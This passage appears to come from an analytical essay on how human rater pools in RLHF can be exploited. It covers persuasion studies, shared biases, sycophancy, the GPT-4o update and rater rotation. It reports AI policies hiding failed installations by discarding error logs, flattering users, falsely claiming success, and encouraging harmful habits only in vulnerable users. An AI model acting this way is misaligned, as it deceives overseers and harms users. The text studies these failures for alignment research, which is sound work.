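This weakens one argument for a varied pool, that a policy is less effective when it can't tell its raters apart and has to use the same tricks on all of them. In this experiment, a single message worked about as well as a personalized one. GPT-4 may have been bad at using the personal information, though, and later models could be better. Tailoring a political argument also differs from singling out unusually vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' models did.

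Susceptibility may also depend on what the AI is trying to achieve. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, had AI models talk to 14,779 British adults about real petitions. The conversations raised signing rates by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while actions changed mainly among people who already did. A test of how well raters resist changing their opinions might therefore miss raters whom a chatbot can easily push into giving a high rating.

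Large effects can reveal something about individuals even when each person takes part only once. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), frequent readers of e-books chose a book with a chatbot's help. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When the chatbot only listed sponsored books first, 26.8% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when it promoted them.

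On that occasion, the promotion must have changed the choices of at least 34% of people, because the share choosing a sponsored book rose by that much. It cannot have worked on more than 61%, because the other 39% chose a book without a sponsor. The experiment doesn't show whether the same people would be persuaded again, or whether some of the 39% were unaffected only because no sponsored book suited their taste.

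Only 22.3% of those who faced active promotion noticed any bias, but when they named the promoted books, they were usually right. If raters noticed an exploit independently at that rate, at least one would notice it in 72% of groups of five and 92% of groups of ten. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intentions, the share who noticed fell to 14.6%, which would lower these figures to 55% and 79%. A pool can therefore be likely to include someone who notices a trick that most of its members miss.

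People who notice an attempt to persuade them do not always resist it. When Salvi and colleagues warned people in advance and labelled the sponsored books, 55.5% still chose one, not significantly fewer than without the warning. They may have decided they liked the book anyway, whereas a rater who spots an invented source has less reason to overlook it.

### Expertise and the habit of checking

Persuadability questionnaires don't seem to be a good way to find resistant raters. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that a scale designed to measure susceptibility to persuasion predicted the results only weakly and inconsistently. People with a greater need for cognition (a taste for effortful thinking) resisted more. The researchers suggest that others may have been less willing to work through the AI's fluent, detailed arguments.

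People were more accurate on questions in fields where they reported more experience, but they were no better at resisting persuasion there. This was true of physics and logic, and in probability the more experienced people were slightly easier to persuade. People were also more confident in the fields they knew. The study relied on self-reported experience, so it may understate what real specialists can do. Still, a developer shouldn't assume that a physicist will resist a persuasive but wrong argument about physics.

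In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), spending about 15 minutes playing the role of a language model in training lowered people's overall odds of being persuaded by AI. The researchers warn that such an exercise may also make people resist good advice. That would be a change in trust, like the difference between the two invented raters above, and would do little to help a pool separate good outputs from bad ones.

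The same study suggests that a developer who uses simulated raters to estimate human raters' susceptibility could get a very inaccurate result. In a test where an AI tries to talk its target into making a payment, OpenAI had reported success rates of up to 57% against another model. In the study, only 32.4% of the people who had not done the exercise gave in.

The most useful expertise may come from experience with the kind of output being judged. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer asked people to judge whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by a person or an AI. Five of them often used language models for writing but had no special training for the task. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been altered to disguise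 their origin. People without that experience did little better than guessing.

A larger crowd of inexperienced people could not easily make up the difference. If each were right 55% of the time and their errors were completely independent, it would take a majority vote of more than 700 of them to match five experienced users. Errors in real crowds overlap, and a majority vote of even 11 effective raters, near the top of the range estimated from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, would be right only about 63% of the time.

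Experts also have a reason to mark an exploit down rather than ignore it. If an unsupported medical claim raised each layperson's rating by two points and lowered each pharmacist's by four, it would lower the average rating once pharmacists gave more than a third of the ratings.

Recognizing AI-written text is a different skill from recognizing a wrong answer. The frequent users relied heavily on characteristic words and also used subtler qualities such as originality. A policy trained on their ratings could learn to avoid those words without improving the content. Experts who look for the same signs would then miss the same outputs, so a pool also needs people who check claims in different ways, such as running the code or looking up the source.

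## Which errors do nearly all raters share?

An output might fool every rater even if a developer recruits pharmacists, programmers and experienced chatbot users. People tend to make the same error for one of three reasons: their senses work alike, they rely on the same mental shortcuts, or they lack the same information. The right correction depends on the reason. Measuring with a ruler corrects an optical illusion better than adding more viewers does, and clearer instructions may weaken a shortcut. Raters who can't see what an AI system did need to be shown more of what it did.

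### Everyone, or just the average person?

An average effect doesn't establish that everyone shares an error, because very different populations can produce the same average. Rouder and Haaf (2021), in *Are There Reliable Qualitative Individual Difference in Cognition?*, explain a method for testing whether everyone shares an effect. Their main example is the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word. They are slower when the word spells a different colour, typically by about 50 milliseconds.

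Here too, noise alone makes some people appear to show the reverse effect. A person's response times vary by about 200 milliseconds from trial to trial, so even if everyone's true effect were exactly 50 milliseconds, about 11% of people would seem faster with mismatched words after 50 trials of each kind. In one data set of roughly that size, 9 of 121 people did.

Rouder and Haaf therefore don't classify people one by one. They compare whole descriptions of the population. Let θ_i be the effect that person i would show after unlimited trials. The possibilities include:

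- Nobody shows the effect: θ_i = 0 for everyone.
- Everyone shows the same effect: θ_i = ν, a single positive number.
- Everyone shows it to a different degree: the θ_i follow a bell curve cut off at zero.
- Some people show it and others don't: each θ_i is either zero or positive.
- Some people are reversed: the θ_i follow an ordinary bell curve, part of which lies below zero.

Each description predicts what the data should look like, and a Bayes factor measures how much better one description predicted the data than another. The predictions can differ sharply. If true effects followed an ordinary bell curve with a mean of 30 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 40, about 77% of people would have a positive effect, and the chance that 100 people all had one would be less than one in a hundred billion. If the same curve were cut off so that no effect could fall below zero, all 100 would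 be certain to have one.

For the 121 people in the Stroop data, a model in which everyone's effect is positive did about six times as well as one that allows reversals. Haaf and Rouder (2018) also concluded in *Some do and some don't?* that everyone shows the Stroop effect. They could get some people to show no effect only under very specific conditions.

A second task gave a more mixed answer. Rouder and Haaf analysed data from 58 people who judged whether a striped patch leaned left or right. Everyone seemed to respond faster when the lean was larger. People also responded 85 milliseconds faster on average to slight rightward leans than to slight leftward ones, a bias that would have looked very convincing in an ordinary significance test. But the data favoured, by about 1,700 to 1, a population in which some people had the opposite bias.

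Rouder and Haaf suspect that biases, meaning tendencies that change people's responses but not how well they perform, may often differ in direction between people. That is mildly encouraging for a varied pool, since a preference for long or confident answers looks more like a bias than like the Stroop effect. Finding out takes a lot of data, though, and they recommend about 100 trials per person in each condition.

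### Errors of perception

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two equally long lines, one with ordinary arrowheads at its ends and the other with arrowheads pointing inwards. The second line looks longer, even after people have measured both. If an exploit worked like this, warning raters about it would not change what they saw.

Many psychologists have believed that the illusion depends on where people grow up. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 cultures. Students in Illinois saw a strong illusion, while San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa hardly seemed to see it. The usual explanation was that people learn the illusion from living among walls and furniture with square corners. If that were right, a developer could find raters immune to the illusion by recruiting where square corners are rare.

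In *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, Amir and Firestone (2025) argue that this explanation is almost certainly false. Their most striking evidence comes from nine children in north India who had been blind since early infancy because of cataracts. Surgeons replaced the lens in one eye, and researchers tested the children two days later, shortly after removing the eyepatch. All nine saw the illusion in every version of the figure. People blind from birth also feel the illusion when they trace raised lines with a finger, at least as strongly as sighted people do.

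Amir and Firestone also find serious problems in the original data. Segall's team excluded more than half of the participants in some groups. One reason for exclusion was always choosing the line that the illusion favours, which would remove some of the most susceptible people. Before the exclusions, the Zulu participants' results were closer to those of the Western groups. An earlier study had found a stronger illusion among two forest-dwelling groups in India than among English people.

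The results from nine children show that the illusion doesn't require years of looking at buildings, but not that it is equally strong everywhere. Other illusions may depend more on culture. *Beyond Muller-Lyer* compares city dwellers in Britain and the United States with people in a Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. It reports profound differences, including in the café wall illusion, where parallel lines appear to tilt. A company that trains image generators might therefore learn something from raters in rural Namibia, although it would be cheaper to measure angles with a program.

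Some errors of perception divide people sharply, even within one university. In the McGurk effect, a video shows a face mouthing "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", and many people hear "da". Basu Mallick, Magnotti and Beauchamp (2015), in *Variability and stability in the McGurk effect*, showed 165 students up to 12 such videos, ten times each. Some students never heard the illusion and others heard it every time. For a typical video, 77% of students heard it in at most 10% or at least 90% of showings. When 40 of the students returned a year later, their overall rates had changed by two percentage points on average, and the two sets of scores correlated at about 0.9.

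A varied pool should handle this kind of error well, because students who didn't hear the illusion usually reported the sound correctly. But the weakest video produced the illusion in 17% of showings and the strongest in 58%, so a majority of raters would be right about the weakest and wrong about the strongest. A policy that could choose among the videos would learn to use the strongest.

A student's susceptibility to one video also did not reliably predict their susceptibility to another. One student heard the illusion half the time overall, but rarely in six of the videos and nearly always in the other five. A developer who screened raters with a single example could easily select people who were resistant to that example but to few others.

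In a second experiment, people who typed what they heard reported the illusion 42% of the time, compared with 69% for people who chose from three options that included it. A rating form with fixed answers might likewise make raters' errors more alike.

### Repetition and belief

People rate statements as more likely to be true when they have seen them before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read trivia statements, wait for minutes or days, then judge the truth of a list of statements, half of which are new. Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder (2020), in *The truth revisited*, applied the everyone-or-some method to eight such data sets, with 38,904 judgments from 1,105 people.

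In five of the data sets, the description that allowed reversals accounted for the results about 1,000 times as well as its nearest competitor. Schnuerch and colleagues estimate that roughly a fifth of the people in those sets trusted repeated statements less than new ones. Two other sets favoured a description in which repetition raises everyone's trust by the same amount, and one was inconclusive. People in those two sets had waited a week before judging the statements, but one of the two was small, so it is unclear whether the delay explains the difference.

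Averaging doesn't remove the effect of repetition, even though a fifth of people rate repeated statements lower rather than higher. The averages in the five data sets include these people, and repetition still raised ratings by 0.07 to 0.28 on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). If people with the reversed reaction reacted as strongly as everyone else, they would have to make up half the pool to cancel that increase.

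People who distrust statements they have read before would also be hard to recruit, because they are hard to identify. Schnuerch and colleagues could be confident that some people showed this reversed effect, but not which people. When they required odds of at least 3 to 1, they could classify only 1.3% of people as reversed, compared with 69% as positive, meaning that repetition increased their belief, and 29% as undecided. People with the reversed effect also make errors, because they distrust repeated truths as well as repeated falsehoods.

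More recent work casts some doubt on the reversals. *The Truth Effect Depends on Need for Cognition*, by Zajdler, Rouder and Schnuerch, analyses two data sets and describes two classes of people, those who show the effect and those who don't. People who enjoy effortful thinking were more likely to show it. In the experiment with consistently wrong AI assistants, people with this trait tended to be more resistant to persuasion, so screening for it could protect a pool against one exploit while exposing it to another. Studies have often disagreed about which traits predict the truth effect, and *A Psychometrics of Individual Differences in the Truth Effect* attributes this largely to unreliable measurement.

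Changing the rating task may reduce the illusory truth effect more than changing the raters. Schnuerch and colleagues note that warning people reduces the effect without eliminating it. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, report that it disappears when people process statements with accuracy in mind. Rating guidelines that ask people to check each claim before forming an overall impression might have a similar benefit. But these experiments used separate trivia statements, and a chatbot answer that repeats its conclusion three times may affect people differently.

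### Confidence, agreement and flattery

Raters can seldom verify everything in an answer, so they also judge it by how it sounds. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo had language models write more and less assertive answers, then asked crowdworkers to mark the errors. Assertiveness distorted how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported. They were asked specifically about facts, so the confident tone must have affected more than how much they liked an answer.

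Raters also tend to favour replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed human comparisons of assistant replies and found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that best predicted which reply people preferred. People sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that endorsed the user's misconception to a correct one.

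These two studies used models that are now old, and neither was designed to test whether everyone responds the same way. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) come closer in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, which examines flattery in advice about personal conflicts, where a chatbot can assure users they did nothing wrong.

In the first experiment with people, 804 participants read one of four stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged against the storyteller each time, but GPT-4o had sided with them. Participants imagined being the storyteller and read either GPT-4o's reply or a version that agreed with the forum. In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as justified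 in some conversations and as unjustified in others.

Participants rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality in both experiments. They trusted the flattering chatbot more and were 13% more inclined to use it again, although it left them surer that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends. They called it objective about as often as other participants called the critical one objective. The effect on these ratings did not vary significantly with the story or with participants' personality, demographics or attitudes to AI.

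Cheng and colleagues conclude that anyone can be susceptible, which goes slightly beyond their data. Each person saw only one version, so the 9% could reflect a mild preference in everyone or a strong one in some people. Either way, recruiting a pool balanced by age, personality or experience with AI probably won't remove the preference.

A larger pool could even make the preference more influential, because averaging reduces the individual disagreements that partly hide it. In the live experiment, flattery raised quality ratings by 0.46 points on a seven-point scale, and the reported margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a person who saw the flattering version would rate it higher than a person who saw the critical version about 59% of the time. With ten people rating each version, the flattering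 one would have the higher average about 77% of the time, and with a hundred rating each, about 99%.

Some of the 0.46 points may not be error, though. The comparison chatbot in the live experiment was instructed to treat the person's behaviour as morally unacceptable. Some participants had probably behaved reasonably, so they had good reason to give that chatbot a low rating. The experiment with the Reddit stories avoids most of this problem because outsiders had judged the storyteller to be at fault. Flattery had much the same advantage there.

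People on the forum condemned behaviour that participants excused when they imagined it as their own. The error may be common among people in the user's position but much rarer among onlookers. If so, a developer could reduce it by asking someone other than the user to rate the reply, which might help more than recruiting more varied users.

In a 2026 article in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues report three experiments with 2,405 people in total. A single conversation with a flattering chatbot made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict. They also found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the user described deception or illegal behaviour. We would expect these results if training had amplified a small preference that most raters share, but they don't prove that human ratings made the models flattering.

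### What no rater can see

Even raters with perfect perception and no biases would make the same error if they all lacked the same fact. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) analyses this problem mathematically. In one example, an AI agent installs software and the rater sees only a log. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so a log without errors could mean either that everything worked or that the agent hid a failure.

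Let s be what really happened, o what the rater observed, and R(s) the value of what happened. The rater considers every history that could have produced o and gives each a probability B(s | o). The rating is then the expected value

rating(o) = sum over s of B(s | o) × R(s)

The formula depends only on o, so two histories that look the same must receive the same rating from that rater. In the log example, B comes down to one number p, the probability that a clean log conceals an error. Suppose that a working installation is worth 10, a hidden failure 0, and an openly reported failure 2, because the user can at least fix it. These values are invented, as are the two raters:

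| What happened | What the log shows | True value | Trusting rater (p = 0.1) | Suspicious rater (p = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | No errors | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | No errors | 0 | 9 | 5 |
| Installation failed, error shown | An error | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two raters disagree strongly about clean logs, but neither can rate the hidden failure lower than the real success. Averaging their ratings, or combining them in any other way, can't separate the two either. The policy therefore earns more reward by hiding a failure than by admitting it.

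Recruiting more suspicious raters would remove the incentive to hide failures only by rewarding the policy more for failing openly than for succeeding. Once the average p exceeds 0.8, hiding a failure no longer increases the policy's reward, but the pool then values a clean log at less than 2 even when the installation worked.

Moderate suspicion causes a different problem. Lang and colleagues show that training can lead a policy to hide its failures (deceptive inflation) or to spend effort making its good work visible (overjustification). A policy facing suspicious raters might, for example, fill its answer with evidence that the user doesn't need.

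Adding raters who can see more helps much more than adding raters who merely hold different beliefs. Suppose a tenth of a trusting pool can run the installed software. A real success then averages 9.1 and a hidden failure 8.1, so the average ratings now distinguish the two. But a hidden failure still scores far higher than an admitted one, and under simple averaging it would keep scoring higher until about 78% of the raters could run the software. It would be easier to stop the agent from discarding error messages, or to show every rater the complete record.

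The simulated chatbot that falsely reported a successful booking exploited the same kind of gap. Such gaps should become more common as AI agents work for hours and people read only a summary of the result. Developers decide what raters see, so they partly control how widely raters share this kind of error.

### The voters of Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena's voters are about as varied and changeable as a rater pool can be, but the site's own researchers have found a consistent taste for certain styles. In *Does style matter?* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added a term for style to the Bradley-Terry formula that the site uses to rank models:

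P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(strength of A − strength of B + γ × style difference))

The style difference covers the length of the two answers and their use of headings, lists and bold type, and each feature has its own γ. Fitting the formula to the votes estimates how much each feature helps an answer win when the two models are equally strong. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models such as GPT-4o mini fell in the rankings, while larger ones such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

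Like the earlier comparisons of formatting, the adjustment can't show that the voters were wrong, because it counts any real benefit of a longer answer as style. Either way, developers who wanted a high ranking had a reason to cater to the voters' taste.

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised a Chatbot Arena score that put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. The score came from an experimental chat version, not the model that people could download. Chatbot Arena responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized this version for human preference. It also published more than 2,000 of the version's contests and said that style and tone had been an important factor in the result. The downloadable version later ranked around 32nd.

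The voters' taste was not the only cause of the gap. The two versions were different models, so some of the gap may reflect real differences in how helpful they were in conversation. Meta had also been able to test privately before the launch, and Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private Meta variants on the site. Choosing the best of 27 scores favours a variant that was lucky as well as one that suits the voters, and luck would still matter if the voters had no bias.

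### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI drew on an even larger pool the same month. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably made the model's sycophancy worse. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

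Thumbs ratings were only one of several changes in the update, which also made more use of users' stored memories and of newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it did so in general. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't estimate how much each change contributed, so we can't tell from this episode what thumbs ratings would have done alone.

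OpenAI's release of a flattering model is better evidence about how well users work as a final check. Before the release, OpenAI gave the model to a small share of users, and their ratings and behaviour suggested that they liked it. The model also did well on OpenAI's standard behavioural tests, but none of them measured flattery. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' impressions, a decision it later called wrong.

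The users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings were numerous and varied, but they were all rating replies to themselves, as were Cheng and colleagues' participants, who preferred flattery. The experts were judging the model's general behaviour. This difference in task mattered more than their small number, although they also knew far more about how the model was supposed to behave.

The public also helped expose the problem. OpenAI says it monitored early use and other signals, including user feedback, for two days after the release, and that by Sunday the model's behaviour was clearly not acceptable. People can enjoy being told they are right in one conversation and still object to a chatbot that tells everyone so, but a thumbs-up button records only their reaction to the single conversation.

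## What does rotating raters add, and what if the model can tell them apart?

The people who pressed ChatGPT's thumbs-up button were a changing pool as well as a large one, because a different mix of users rated replies every day. Their ratings still probably made GPT-4o more flattering. New raters can't correct a preference that they share with the people they replace, so rotation has to help in more specific ways. Developers can rotate raters by:

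- Random assignment: the developer draws a rater at random for each output. This stops one person's errors from dominating a topic.
- Replacement: new people join between training rounds. They may reject exploits that worked only because of who was in the old pool.
- Limited contact: nobody rates the same model for long. This can stop exploits that depend on a rater becoming familiar with a model.

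These benefits shrink if the policy can adapt its outputs to the person rating them.

### Drawing a rater at random

If a share s of the pool marks like Ana and the rest mark like Ben, a randomly drawn rater gives the fake citation an expected mark of 3 + 6s, which is also the whole pool's average. Random assignment therefore creates the same incentives as having everyone rate everything, so an exploit that raises the pool's average mark is rewarded just as much when raters are drawn at random.

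However, the marks are noisier. The standard deviation of a single mark is 6 × √(s(1 − s)), or 3 points when half of the pool falls for the citation. This matters little in reinforcement learning, because the policy learns from many outputs of the same kind. Over 100 fake citations, the standard deviation of the average mark drops to 0.3 points.

Noise does more damage when a developer keeps only the best of many answers. In the earlier example, each question has 100 answers, about one of which contains a fake citation. If Ana and Ben both mark every answer, an excellent answer almost always wins. If each answer goes to one of them at random, a fake citation wins whenever Ana receives at least one, which happens for 39% of questions. The average quality of the winner then falls from about 8 to about 6, no better than an ordinary answer. Having one randomly chosen rater mark all the answers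 to a question is slightly better, at 6.4, because Ben then marks half of the questions alone and no fake citation wins those.

Random assignment is still much safer than letting one person handle a whole topic. If Ana marks all the medical questions, the policy can learn to invent sources in medical answers and nowhere else. It can do this without any information about Ana, because the topic predicts who will rate the answer. This is a problem for developers who want pharmacists to check drug questions, but they can reduce it by assigning each question at random to one of several pharmacists.

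### Bringing in new raters between rounds

A small pool may reward an exploit just because of who happens to be in it. Suppose that 30% of people react to fake citations as Ana does. A fake citation beats an ordinary answer only if more than half of the pool falls for it, which would happen in about 5% of randomly recruited pools of ten. A developer with such a pool could replace it, and the new pool would have only about a 5% chance of making the same mistake.

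But the new pool will have unusual weaknesses of its own. A policy that tries many tricks will lose most of those that depended on the old raters and may find others that work on the new ones. If the developer discards the old ratings at every change, the number of exploits that pay stays about the same. If the developer keeps them, the pool effectively grows with each round:

| Rounds, with ten new raters in each | Chance that an exploit pays if it fools 30% of people | Chance that it pays if it fools 70% of people |
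|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 85% |
| 2 | 1.7% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 99% |

With more raters, an exploit that fools a minority of them almost never succeeds, but one that fools a majority almost always does. The table also overstates the protection against exploits that appear late. If the policy first invents a source in the fourth round, the 30 earlier raters have never judged an invented source, so only the ten newest raters' opinions count. The developer could ask some of the earlier raters to judge the latest outputs as well.

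*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied the effect of repeating RLHF rounds without changing the rater. The simulated rater was a 7-billion-parameter reward model, like the one in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions and the simulated rater chose between them. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimized a policy against it. The outputs, labels and trained reward model were therefore new in every round, but the standard of judgment stayed the same.

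Overoptimization fell substantially over four rounds. In the first round, policies that had drifted far from the starting model (a KL above about 200) got negative scores from the simulated rater. By the fourth, policies that had drifted just as far kept positive scores if the researchers had restarted each policy from the original model. The gap between the training score and the simulated rater's score narrowed each round. But progress slowed after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method they tried.

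The researchers' reward models worked best when they learned from the comparisons of all rounds so far, which supports keeping old ratings when new raters arrive. Restarting the policy also worked better than continuing to train the previous one. Policies that were not restarted failed to recover after overoptimizing in the second round, partly because long training had left little variety in their outputs. So unless the developer also restarts the policy, it may keep using a trick it has already learned even when new raters mark that trick down.

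As in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the simulated rater had no blind spots of its own for new raters to correct. Wolf and colleagues' results also suggest that if a developer brings in new raters and overoptimization falls, the improvement may have nothing to do with the raters being new, because fresh ratings from the old ones might have worked as well.

### Do newcomers notice different things?

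Company auditing offers real-world evidence on rotation. The European Union requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change the partner who leads their audit after at most seven years and the audit firm after ten, although member states can shorten or extend the ten-year limit. One aim is to have the accounts examined by someone who has not already accepted last year's reasoning.

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, examined 6,103 annual observations of non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022. Auditors there must publish the matters they considered most significant in each audit. The list of matters changed considerably when a new audit firm took over, but only a little when a new partner from the same firm did. Federsel suggests that a firm's standard procedures and the team members who stay on may limit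 a new partner's influence.

By analogy, replacing some raters with others from the same supplier, under the same guidelines, may do little more than changing the partner within an audit firm. Changing the supplier and the guidelines might have a larger effect. But this study measured what auditors flagged, not how many errors they caught, and a different list of concerns isn't necessarily a better one.

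Research is divided on whether rotating auditors improves audit quality. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, classified 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. The results were favorable to rotation in 43 studies, unfavorable in 41, neutral in 33 and mixed in 11. Researchers also disagree about whether it matters more to change the audit partner or the firm. Federsel cites an Italian study that attributed better audits to new partners and found no additional benefit from new firms.

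### Preventing familiarity

Rotation has a stronger record in experiments on bribery, where the problem is the relationship between two people. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, had students play 30 rounds of a game in which one player could send another up to nine points. The experiment tripled any amount that the second player accepted. The second player then chose between two options:

- The honest option gave both players 36 points.
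- The corrupt option gave the sender 56 points and the recipient 30, and cost each of the 16 other people in the session 3 points.

Accepting a payment also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings. A recipient who cared only about money and expected no further payments would accept the bribe and still choose the honest option, so the sender had to rely on the recipient to return the favour.

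Some pairs stayed together for all 30 rounds, while other players got a randomly chosen partner each round. With random partners, the average offer fell from 2.93 points to 1.65, and the share of corrupt decisions fell from 43.3% to 14.3%. Recipients of an offer were also less likely to return the favour. Abbink later published the experiment as *Staff rotation as an anti-corruption policy*.

The players with random partners were in groups of three senders and three recipients, although nobody told them this. They therefore met the same partner in the next round about a third of the time, on average, without knowing it. Much of the effect presumably came from their inability to recognize one another, which matters here because models may be able to recognize their raters.

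Later experiments mostly agree. Bühren (2020), in *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, found that people playing officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, found that rotation reduced how often officials accepted bribes and how many harmful decisions followed, but not the share of players who offered bribes.

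*The efficacy of geographic staff rotation in preventing corruption* (Bergin, 2023) reviewed rotation in customs services and found that nearly all the evidence supporting it came from economic models and laboratory experiments. After one customs office in Moldova rotated 80% of its staff, it reportedly collected more revenue in a week than it had in the previous month. But corrupt networks in Serbia quickly adapted to officials' new postings, and a Mexican customs official sold a secret rotation schedule to criminal groups. Rotation can also fail because the same corrupt practice exists everywhere staff are sent. At one customs office in Shenzhen, several rounds of rotation did not stop bribery that staff had copied from other divisions.

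A chatbot can offer its raters praise or agreeable company, even though it doesn't normally pay them. Someone who talks to the same model for weeks might grow fond of it, or come to trust it and stop checking its answers. This could happen even if the model doesn't remember the rater. Limiting each rater's contact with the model could prevent this kind of leniency, but not exploits that work the first time a rater uses it, such as fake citations.

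Research on auditors gives some reason to doubt that familiarity does much harm. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz studied US public companies from 2008 to 2014. The trade publication CPA Practice Advisor puts their sample at 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory partner changes. The researchers found no evidence that audits got worse the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little support for the idea that a new partner brings a useful fresh look. But the partners already knew that they would have to leave after a few years and that their successors would see their work, so the result can't show what would happen if auditors, or raters, could stay indefinitely.

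### The experience that leaves with a rater

Rotation can also remove the raters who have learned to recognize an exploit. According to Florio, opponents of auditor rotation similarly warn that knowledge of the client is lost when the auditor changes, and that a new auditor who is still learning may miss serious errors.

A simple model shows how this could affect a rater pool. Suppose that every rater falls for the first L examples of an exploit and recognizes all later ones. If raters leave after meeting N examples, and N is larger than L, the share of examples that fool them is

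s = L / N

If raters need to see ten fake citations before they can spot them, those who see 50 before leaving are fooled by 20% of them, and fake citations get an average mark of 4.2. Raters who see only 15 are fooled by two thirds of them, and the average mark rises to 7. In this example, fake citations score higher than ordinary answers whenever raters leave before seeing 20 of them.

A rater has to judge 2,000 outputs to see 20 with fake citations if they appear in one output in a hundred, but only 40 outputs if they appear in half. Fast rotation therefore hinders detection most for exploits that are still rare, which are also the ones a developer would most like to catch early. This applies only if raters find out about their mistakes. If nobody tells Ana that the cited web pages don't exist, she won't learn to spot fake citations, however many she sees.

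Some forms of rotation avoid this loss. Abbink's players changed partners but stayed in the experiment, and a developer with several models could move experienced raters between them. A developer who brings in new people could replace only part of the pool at a time and give newcomers examples of known exploits. Gipper and colleagues found that audit firms do something similar by having the next partner shadow the current one. But newcomers may also pick up their predecessors' blind spots, which reduces the benefit of replacing anyone.

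### When the output can depend on the rater

So far we have assumed that the policy writes the same answer whoever rates it. Williams and colleagues dropped that assumption in simulated therapy conversations, where users described problems such as gambling or smoking. Nearly all the users rated sound advice higher, but a small minority gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged the harmful habit.

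The researchers used a language model to play the users and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down, trained the chatbot on both, and repeated the process. The chatbot could also see a short profile of each user, which for vulnerable users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot.

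Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while treating almost everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were about the same as before training. Extra safety training and automatic filtering of the training conversations did not reliably solve the problem in the experiments.

Expected reward explains why the other 98% of users offered so little protection. If the policy has to treat everyone alike, an exploit that gains a points from a susceptible share s and loses b points with everyone else has an average effect of

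s × a − (1 − s) × b

If s is 2% and a and b are both 3 points, this is a loss of 2.88 points, so training discourages the exploit. If the policy can recognize the susceptible raters and use the exploit only on them, the second term disappears and the average gain is s × a, or 0.06 points. That gain is small, but no rater is left to mark the exploit down.

The average also understates the incentive. The exploit still earns the full 3 points in a conversation with a susceptible person, however rare such people are. Adding resistant raters may slow the policy's learning, because the exploit works in fewer conversations, but it doesn't change which reply earns the most in those conversations.

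### How good does the recognition have to be?

In practice a policy has to guess from imperfect clues. If the clues in a conversation put the chance that the rater is susceptible at p, the exploit pays when

p × a > (1 − p) × b

With equal gains and losses, p has to be above 50%. The rarer susceptible raters are, the stronger the clues must be. If they make up half of the pool, any clue that is more common among them is enough, but if they make up 2%, the clue has to be at least 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. Dilution therefore offers some protection when raters are hard to tell apart.

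Williams and colleagues also ran experiments in which half of the users were vulnerable, and varied the clues to which users these were. In one experiment, vulnerable and other users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

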